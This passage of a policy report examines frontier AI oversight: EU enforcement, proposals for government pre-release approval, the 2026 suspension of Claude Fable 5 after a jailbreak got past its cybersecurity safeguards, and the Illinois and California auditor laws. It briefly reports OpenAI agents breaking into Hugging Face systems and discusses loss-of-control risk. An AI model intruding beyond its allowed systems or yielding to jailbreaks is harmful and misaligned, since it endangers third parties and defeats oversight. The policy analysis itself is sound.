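Politics could also slow enforcement. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase tensions with Washington. Even if the Commission has strong evidence, it may hesitate to recall a leading American model.

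### Who writes the definitions?

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. They can then present these value judgements as technical facts in their reports.

One of her examples comes from the GPT-6 Astra system card. When Astra refused a task in a test of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, because counting refusals as failures would have made Astra look safer. A reader comparing two companies' scores might not notice if they had counted refusals differently.

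Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where such choices arise. Each provider would have to state what it chose at every point and why. Officials could then compare providers and question the outliers. She thinks fixed safety standards are overly optimistic because the technology changes quickly.

Her criticism is largely right about the Code but less persuasive about the Commission's legal powers, because neither Article 55 nor Article 93 makes a provider's own definition of acceptable risk binding on officials. Her list would help officials find the judgements they wanted to challenge, but it would not establish what level of risk to accept. The AI Office could therefore have thorough records of why providers disagreed and still have no rule for choosing between them.

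In an informal paper from October, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of European experts who could work inside the laboratories during development and testing, assess risks, and slow or stop work on models they considered too risky. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued on 1 December that voluntary promises by companies were not enough, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the paper also calls for the evaluators to have security clearance.

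Such a team could solve the timing problem with Model Reports, because its members would see the evidence while the company could still change the model. They might also have noticed weak containment before the attack on Hugging Face. Giving the team the power to halt development would probably require new legislation, particularly if the research exemption covers testing. Governments would also have to decide who could overrule the team and what evidence it would need to stop a project worth billions of euros.

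The team would need specialists whom the AI Office already struggles to find. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had supported a safety unit of 100. They also urged the Commission to pay more and hire faster, as Britain's AI Security Institute had done, or risk losing the best candidates to the institute.

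## Should a government agency approve safeguards before release?

The European Commission can overrule a provider's judgement, but the provider doesn't need its permission to release a model. By contrast, a company can't sell a drug or run a nuclear reactor until it has convinced a regulator.

### How drug and nuclear regulators decide

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug:

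1. The company tests the drug in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its plan for trials in people. It can start them after 30 days unless the FDA objects.
2. It runs the trials, usually in three phases, and often agrees with the FDA beforehand on what would count as success.
3. It applies for approval with the trial data, details of how it will make the drug, and a label stating what the drug is for.
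4. FDA scientists reanalyse the data, inspect factories and trial sites, and sometimes consult outside experts.
5. The FDA approves the drug or tells the company what is missing. It can withdraw approval later if new dangers emerge.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company seeking approval for a drug needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works, and enough information to show that it is safe for the use on the label. The FDA must refuse approval if the information is insufficient. The agency can analyse samples in its own laboratories but rarely runs clinical trials, so it mostly judges evidence that the applicant paid for.

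Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over this work from HSE, assesses an operator's safety case:

1. The operator applies for a site licence, and the ONR checks that it has the staff and organisation to run a plant safely.
2. The operator writes a safety case that identifies faults that could release radiation, describes the safeguards against each, and argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
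3. ONR specialists compare the case with the regulator's published principles. Where they have doubts, they question the operator or commission their own analysis.
4. The operator stops at set points, such as before loading fuel, until the ONR lets it continue.
5. Once the plant is running, the operator keeps the case up to date. Inspectors visit, and the ONR can order a shutdown.

The operator bears the burden of proof and stays responsible for safety after it gets permission. ONR staff can inspect equipment and check calculations, but they can't cause a meltdown in a finished reactor to test its safeguards. An AI agency would have an advantage over both regulators because it could run the actual model and attack its safeguards.

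Who bears the burden of proof can determine whether a model is released. Suppose the law limits the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.1%, which in the earlier hypothetical example means that filters may miss no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If testers make 300 attempts and none gets through, the result supports a miss rate below 1%, but not below 0.1%. A developer that had to prove its safeguards adequate would need to continue testing to about 3,000 attempts. If the agency instead had to prove them inadequate, it would have no failures to cite, and the developer could release the model.

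### A hazard scale and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned US policy proposal, would have the government define how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs. It bases this approach on two existing scales. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by how far the harm from an accident could spread. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sets four biosafety levels for laboratories, from level 1, where researchers can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench, to level 4, where they handle viruses such as Ebola in a sealed laboratory, often in pressurised suits.

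Under the proposal, NIST (the federal standards institute), the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define and publish the AI levels and the safeguards for each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. The agencies might, for example, require identity checks and monitoring for a model that can coach a novice through making a known pathogen, and ban public access to one that can design a new pathogen.

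With a scale like this, officials would set one standard of adequacy for all models at a given level. Developer A from the earlier example could no longer choose a single filter and call it sufficient. However, a fixed list of required safeguards can become outdated. A laboratory's sealed doors will work just as well against Ebola next year, but a filter may fail as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak.

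Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as examiners already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. Like the team Hungary proposed for Europe, they would review safeguards while developers were still building a model, to catch weak containment early.

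The proposal does not require companies to get the examiners' approval before releasing a model, or specify what examiners could do if they found the model's safeguards too weak. It sets out penalties only for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies that conceal serious risks could face civil liability. For commercial models, Congress would still have to decide whether examiners could stop a release or only report a problem.

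### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two new bills and a revised older one that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug regulation, because it would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model.

The American AI Security Act, from Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological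 weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

Other bills rely on emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A bill Anthropic has circulated would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model and would bar other federal agencies from suspending one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

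| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Refuse approval before release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Block a dangerous model | Bipartisan House discussion draft |
| American AI Security Act | Make release depend on NSA recommendations | Introduced on 10 November, referred to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | Issue an emergency order | Introduced with bipartisan support, since revised |
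| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents | Supporters plan to press for it in the new Congress |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a federal judge | Private draft |

These differences affect who has to prove what. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer without approval has to wait. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to find an imminent danger before acting. Anthropic's draft would require a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The draft would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a model with untested safeguards could stay on the market because nobody could show a near-term danger.

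The American AI Security Act falls somewhere in between. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, but the developer could go ahead if the NSA missed the deadline. Human drug trials can similarly begin if the FDA doesn't object in time, but a drug can't be sold without the agency's approval. An NSA team with too many models to review could let a dangerous one through by missing the deadline.

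Some proposals go beyond approving individual models. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to obtain a federal charter, as national banks do, and to get approval before releasing high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. In California, an expert panel has recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

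### Why the government suspended Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw models over their safeguards, without any of these laws. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off worldwide.

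The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had reported a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). The method allowed the model to identify certain software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

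Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also warned that no developer could release a frontier model if every isolated jailbreak led to a withdrawal.

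That warning is persuasive, because some jailbreaks will get past any current safeguards, and a rule that allows none would amount to a ban. Anthropic's comparison with other models is weaker evidence that Fable 5 was safe enough, since all the models might have been too dangerous. But the comparison makes it fair to ask why the government restricted only Anthropic.

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and its AI testing centre on a new filter for the reported jailbreak. Anthropic says the filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of test cases, but this figure doesn't show how well the safeguards resist other techniques. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the next day. The government never said what it required, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter met a standard or was just enough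 to end the negotiation.

The Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That law lets officials send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. The secrecy of the process makes this hard to prove or rule out.

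In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

### The case for approval

An elected government has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear than a company that profits from the release. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk, but most people exposed to a biological attack have no say over OpenAI's leadership. In a letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

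Approval could also hold every developer to the same test, so that a reckless company could no longer win customers from a cautious one by using weaker safeguards. Under OpenAI's current framework, the company can relax its own safeguards in response to a competitor's weak ones.

Both benefits depend on officials publishing the test. In June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. The White House finished the framework for these reviews by early August but has kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the public can't see what officials ask for, which companies took part or how their models performed, a secret federal test is barely more accountable to them than a company's own.

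In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) points out that governments can keep sensitive methods secret without hiding the rules. The US has long published export-control thresholds for encryption strength and chip performance while keeping its assessment methods classified. The government could likewise publish which AI capabilities trigger a review and how long the review will take, but keep secret the attacks it uses to test the safeguards.

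### Expertise, delay and capture

Governments have some of the necessary expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for three years, though it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. But finding a jailbreak is easier than judging whether a whole set of safeguards is adequate, and an approval agency would have to make that judgment for every major release.

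The methods are also immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a plan for federal AI rules, warned that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors did not yet exist, and expected them to take years to build. Six months looks very short for the hazard scale in the November framework, unless the agencies publish a rough version and revise it often.

Delay has drawbacks even when the reviewers are competent. A hospital may wait longer for a model that could find the flaws in its software. The government seems to have recognised this during the Fable 5 suspension, when it let organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again three days before lifting the order. Models also change so quickly that a 60-day review could take longer than the gap between two versions. OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card seven weeks after news that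 it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

A sensible law would let developers repair safeguards without waiting for approval. Otherwise, a company that discovered a dangerous jailbreak might have to leave it open for weeks while an agency reviewed the new filter. The American AI Security Act would require a new review only after a "substantial" modification, but regulators would have to make clear that urgent repairs don't count as substantial.

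Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, a problem known as capture. Resident examiners would be especially at risk, since they would see the same engineers every day and might hope to work for the company later. Rotating examiners between companies and restricting their next jobs would help. The Fable 5 order suggests that politicians could also use approval to punish a company they dislike. Published criteria, written reasons and quick court appeals would make both kinds of abuse harder.

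### Can anyone write the test yet?

The FDA can test whether patients who took a drug did better than similar patients who didn't. An AI agency can't make that comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, and attackers, unlike diseases, study the safeguards and change their methods. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares today's models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and research. The columnist sees little prospect of certifying a model as truly safe. He also acknowledges that if the worst fears about AI are right, people may not get a second chance to learn from an accident.

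An approval test doesn't have to guarantee complete safety. The US Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public but doesn't define it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has given the phrase meaning through published rules and individual decisions. Congress could use similarly broad language for AI and require the regulator to publish what it accepts, including the residual risk, the red-teaming behind each estimate and the safety margin. Early decisions would be crude and sometimes wrong, but they would give the next developer and the public a published standard to challenge, which the Fable 5 order did not.

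The ONR's approach suits frontier AI better than a single decision at release. An agency could require permission before a developer gives a new model internet access, before employees use it widely and before public release. OpenAI already reviews its own models at similar stages, so the main change would be that the agency also has to agree. At the first stage, the agency could concentrate on containment, which is easier to test than the behaviour of millions of future users.

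### The administration's case for voluntary measures

Trump's June order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, and the White House believes the United States must stay ahead of China. He also considers AI critical to the American stock market, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He encourages companies to police themselves, as in the voluntary White House accord they signed in September.

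The libertarian Cato Institute supports that accord because companies and officials can adapt voluntary commitments as models change. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish companies that break public promises. But it criticises the accord for not limiting when and how the government may intervene, and cites the Fable 5 restrictions as an example of the resulting uncertainty.

Critics reply that companies can leave a voluntary system or decide how much to reveal. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argue that transparency will not be enough without binding standards, especially after the summer's incidents. The Fable 5 order also undermines the claim that the current approach avoids government control. De Mooy suggests that developers cooperate with the supposedly voluntary reviews because refusing would probably be worse for them. They therefore already face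 some of the pressure of a licensing system, without its deadlines or published rules.

Competition with China is a better argument against long delays than against approval itself. An American company could lose its lead during a two-month wait, but requiring the company to protect its model weights from theft would help preserve that lead.

Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats from January. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed an approval law, overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives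 would have to join them.

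## What can an independent auditor certify?

While Congress debates whether officials should approve models, Illinois has passed a law requiring private auditors to audit the largest developers every year from 2028. California has written rules for AI auditors, and six companies promised the White House in September 2026 that they would work with an auditor. How much assurance an audit provides depends on what the auditor set out to check.

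### Compliance, controls and adequacy

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law and its own framework require. A review of internal controls examines how the developer makes sure it keeps its promises, including who is responsible, whether they have the authority to act, and whether the records would reveal a failure. An adequacy assessment judges whether the safeguards are enough, regardless of what the framework requires.

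Suppose developer C relies on a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. In its framework, C promises that before release the filter will stop at least 95% of the requests in C's own test. C also promises that staff will repeat the test every month and that the head of safety will take the model offline if the score drops below 95%.

A compliance auditor reads the records, finds that the filter scored 97% before launch and has stayed above 95% since, and passes C. An auditor reviewing internal controls also passes C, after finding that the sales team can't alter the scores, that the head of safety reports to the board, and that she took the model offline within an hour in a drill.

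An adequacy assessor starts by estimating the risk from attempts that get past the filter. In the earlier invented example, there are 1,000 attempts a year, and each one that succeeds has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A filter that stops 97% of attempts leaves a yearly risk of about 3%, which is 300 times the level at which the British transport limits rule out an accident with 1,000 deaths. The assessor then notices that C's test contains only plainly worded requests. When she disguises the same requests as fiction or splits them into harmless-looking parts, the filter stops 80%. At that rate, 200 attempts get through each year and the yearly risk is about 18%.

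C fails for two reasons. First, its test overstates how well the filter works against real attackers, which is a technical finding that any competent tester could confirm. Second, C has accepted too much risk, but an auditor can conclude this only by comparing the risk with a limit. If the law doesn't set one, the auditor has to choose it, and a decision about public safety passes from one private company to another. An auditor without a limit could still publish its own estimate of the risk and let others decide whether to tolerate it.

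### What the Illinois auditor has to check

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the annual audit as Illinois's most notable addition to the template the state shares with California and New York. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire its first auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

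The developer picks the auditor, who doesn't need a licence or the state's approval. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by bringing in specialists. A small research group with the right experts might also qualify, but it would have to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which few such groups have needed to learn.

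Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. This excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, or one in which the developer has invested. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers a firm that also earns consulting fees from the developer. The developer can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the results. The developer can still hire a different firm the following year.

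The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The Act doesn't expressly give auditors a right to test the model or interview staff, though an auditor could argue that it can't do the job without them. The developer can require auditors to work on its premises and restrict them from taking notes or from copying and keeping documents. These restrictions make sense for material that would help attackers, such as the design of a filter. But without notes, an auditor may later struggle to show how it reached its conclusions.

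The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties Illinois shares with California on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and misleading statements. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check compliance with them. The auditor does, however, have to check whether the developer followed the part of its framework on identifying and responding to incidents.

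As in California, the ban on misleading statements comes closest to addressing adequacy. If C announced that its filter made a catastrophe "extremely unlikely", the auditor would need to ask whether C had reasonable grounds for saying so. The test with only plain requests would be evidence that it did not.

### "Substantially complied"

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, a phrase the Act doesn't define. Developer B in the earlier example released its model before the promised identity checks were ready. One auditor might find that B had substantially complied because everything else was in place, while another might disagree because the identity checks were the main protection against misuse in advanced biology. Either auditor would have to describe the missing checks if it considered them a material deviation, explain why B departed from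 its promise, and include any recommendations for improving B's compliance processes. A reader could then judge the failure without relying on the overall verdict.

The report must also contain a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has appointed senior people to carry out its commitments and given them enough power to do so. This assessment could produce some of the report's most useful findings. At OpenAI, for example, an auditor could examine how often the chief executive overruled the Safety Advisory Group and whether the group had enough time to review the evidence before a release. These findings might explain why the company approved a weak filter, though they wouldn't show how well a filter works.

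The audit report names the auditors and discloses their conflicts of interest. It explains their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself, on much the same grounds as in California. Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version. The Attorney General might obtain the full report in a lawsuit, and the Act exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom of information requests.

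In Illinois, a developer can be fined for failing to have an audit or for breaking its own framework. An unfavourable audit is not itself an offence, but the report could give the Attorney General the evidence needed to sue. California's Attorney General has no such regular source of evidence.

The audit will often come too late to affect a release. The developer has to hire an auditor every year, but the Act doesn't set a deadline for finishing the report. A company could release a model in February, receive the auditor's report in December and publish it the following January, after people had used the model for 11 months.

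### The case for a modest audit

*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, July 2026) calls the Illinois audit "relatively modest" because the auditor verifies that a developer followed its published framework but doesn't evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The centre adds that experts generally consider safety benchmarks contested and elusive, so an adequacy audit would have had no agreed test to apply. The enacted text is slightly broader than the centre's description, since it also covers the statutory duties in Section 10 and the internal controls. But the centre is right that the audit doesn't assess whether safeguards are adequate, so developer C could expect a clean report.

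Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards.

The centre finds this argument weak because auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and the prospect of paid work will encourage them to develop the skills. It expects the law to increase auditing expertise nationwide. The audit's limited scope also helps answer the objection, because an auditor who checks whether C ran its test every month can use C's own framework as the criterion and doesn't need an accepted standard for safe AI. The industry groups would have had a much stronger case against a compulsory audit of whether safeguards are adequate.

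Vague frameworks are a more serious obstacle. The centre gives the example of a developer that writes that it "may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't find that the developer broke this promise, since "may" allows it to do nothing. Audits therefore give developers one more reason to prefer vague promises. The centre suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The agency might use that guidance to advise auditors to list every commitment they found too vague to check. A long list would embarrass the developer without requiring anyone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

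New York's legislature included a similar audit requirement in the RAISE Act but dropped it after months of negotiations that, according to the centre, industry heavily influenced. A New York official who doubts what a developer has published therefore won't have an annual auditor's report to compare it with, unless Illinois requires the developer to publish one, as it probably will for most large developers.

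### How California recognises auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

SB 813 creates a category of state-recognised auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for recognition and develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. Grounds for losing recognition include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

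The agency decides who qualifies as an auditor, but the law doesn't require it to decide how safe a model must be. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which the agency considers along with their qualifications. It also convenes working groups to help identify standards. Their members must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know where the difficulties are, but their employers have an interest in standards they can already meet.

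An organisation recognised under SB 813 could assess whether safeguards are adequate, because it must have expertise in the risks from an AI system as well as the paperwork. Two such organisations could still reach opposite conclusions about C's 3% risk, even though the state reviewed each organisation's methods when recognising it.

A developer gains only a small legal benefit from such an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the developer's audit in line with a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if an attacker used the developer's model to hurt people and the victims sued, the developer could present its audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the jury could still find that it had been careless. Failing to meet one of these standards doesn't by itself make a company liable. Under the law, recognition of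 an auditor is expressly not a state endorsement of any AI model.

SB 813 creates a list of people who could assess AI's dangers and lets developers decide whether to hire them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* slightly overstates the law by presenting it as the first framework of its kind in the country and as proof that California is taking the lead on assessing those dangers.

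AB 1405 regulates the conduct of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed its framework under SB 53 seems to qualify. To register, an auditor mainly has to pay a fee and supply information, such as its methods and any accreditations. The agency publishes this information with a warning that the state doesn't endorse the auditor.

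AB 1405 has stricter independence rules than the Illinois Act. Auditors can't:

- take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement
- audit a safeguard or process that they helped to design or run
- seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit
- assign someone who had a major role in the audited work as the client's employee in the previous 12 months

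AB 1405's restriction on jobs with clients ends with the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the client days later. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of AB 1405's.

A registered auditor must describe the limitations of each audit, including any gaps in the auditor's access. If C refused to let the auditor test the filter, the client's report would have to mention this. The auditor must also keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years. This may be difficult for a firm that audits the same developer under the Illinois Act, which lets developers restrict what auditors keep. The firm and the developer might have to agree on a secure archive at the developer's offices.

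Under AB 1405, anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General. If the auditor is an accountant, the state accountancy board investigates. The bill gives developers no legal advantage for using a registered auditor, except that unregistered auditors can't lawfully do the work after 2028.

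California may make these arrangements mandatory. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit duties and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The first Illinois audits will start before California's system is fully running. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois duty begins, and its registry may open a year later.

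### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. It sets out four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
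2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure the company deals with the problems they find.

The external auditor mostly reviews internal controls. Under the Accord, an auditor could confirm that C's filter works as C intended without asking whether C should have intended something better. The promise about hacking is more demanding because it describes a result. If a model broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, an auditor could report that the controls had failed even if staff had followed every procedure.

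The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so the companies that hire the auditors will help decide what the auditors check. The Accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. The companies accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

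The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that task force officials have since met the companies. The task force's deadline suggests that at least some of the companies had not yet appointed an auditor. OpenAI's November agreements with METR and three other assessors only partly satisfy the Accord's third layer, because none of the four assessors checks the company's controls as a whole.

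Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if companies had to use accredited auditors. Her question is still a fair one to ask about the Accord, which lets signatory companies choose their auditors. California will partly address this once its agency can remove auditors from its lists.

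| | Illinois Act | SB 813 | AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a developer need an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Only as a voluntary promise |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Developer | Developer | Developer, among registered auditors from 2029 | Company |
| What does the auditor judge? | Compliance with Section 10, and internal controls | Risk, using methods the auditor proposed | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether controls work as intended |
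| Legal benefit for the developer | Avoids a fine for having no audit | Audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit | None | None |

The Illinois agency can let developers meet their duties under the state Act by following federal rules, but only if those rules require equivalent audits and incident reports. The Accord would probably not qualify, since its four layers include no duty to report incidents.

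### Grading the strength of an audit

Two auditors can certify the same claim after very different amounts of work, so accountants distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. An auditor giving limited assurance asks questions, looks for inconsistencies and reports that nothing suggested the claim was wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to say the claim is right in all important respects. To give limited assurance on C's 97% score, an auditor might read the test report and interview the staff who wrote it. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably want to rerun part of the test from the original records.

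In January 2026, AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage to promote outside audits, proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest resembles the limited-access outside testing that developers already allow. The highest would give enough confidence to support an international agreement, in which each country would have to assume the others might cheat.

An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission write standards at two levels, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" covering matters such as a system's reliability, security and foreseeable risks, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The legislature left both out of the final law.

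These proposals grade different things, and a label that combined them could mislead people. An auditor might establish with great confidence that C's filter scores above 95% on C's test. If C then advertised the highest level of assurance, a hospital choosing an AI supplier could easily conclude that the model was very safe. A clear certificate would state both the claim and the strength of the evidence, for example "reasonable assurance that the filter met the developer's own 95% target". The Illinois Act calls for auditors to explain their methods but doesn't specify a level of assurance.

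### When the client pays the reviewer

Companies have paid their own financial auditors for generations, and the arrangement has sometimes failed badly. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts in accounts that Andersen had approved. Andersen would have risked losing both sets of fees if it had challenged those accounts.

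In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the same clients and put independent directors in charge of hiring and paying them. The lead auditor has to hand over a client after five years. The act also created an oversight board that registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. Companies still pay for their own audits, but the managers whose figures are being audited no longer control the contract.

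Illinois and California have adopted only some of these protections. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work, and both the Illinois Act and SB 813 ban pay that depends on results. California's agency can act on complaints about a registered auditor, but neither law sets up routine inspections of auditors' work. None of the three laws requires a developer's independent directors to choose the auditor or limits how many years an auditor can serve. The Accord's board committee would be well placed to choose the auditor, since it already receives the auditor's reports.

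Credit ratings resemble adequacy assessments because a rating agency judges how risky a bond is. The company selling the bond usually pays for the rating and can switch to an agency that offers a better one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to thousands of securities backed by risky mortgages. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

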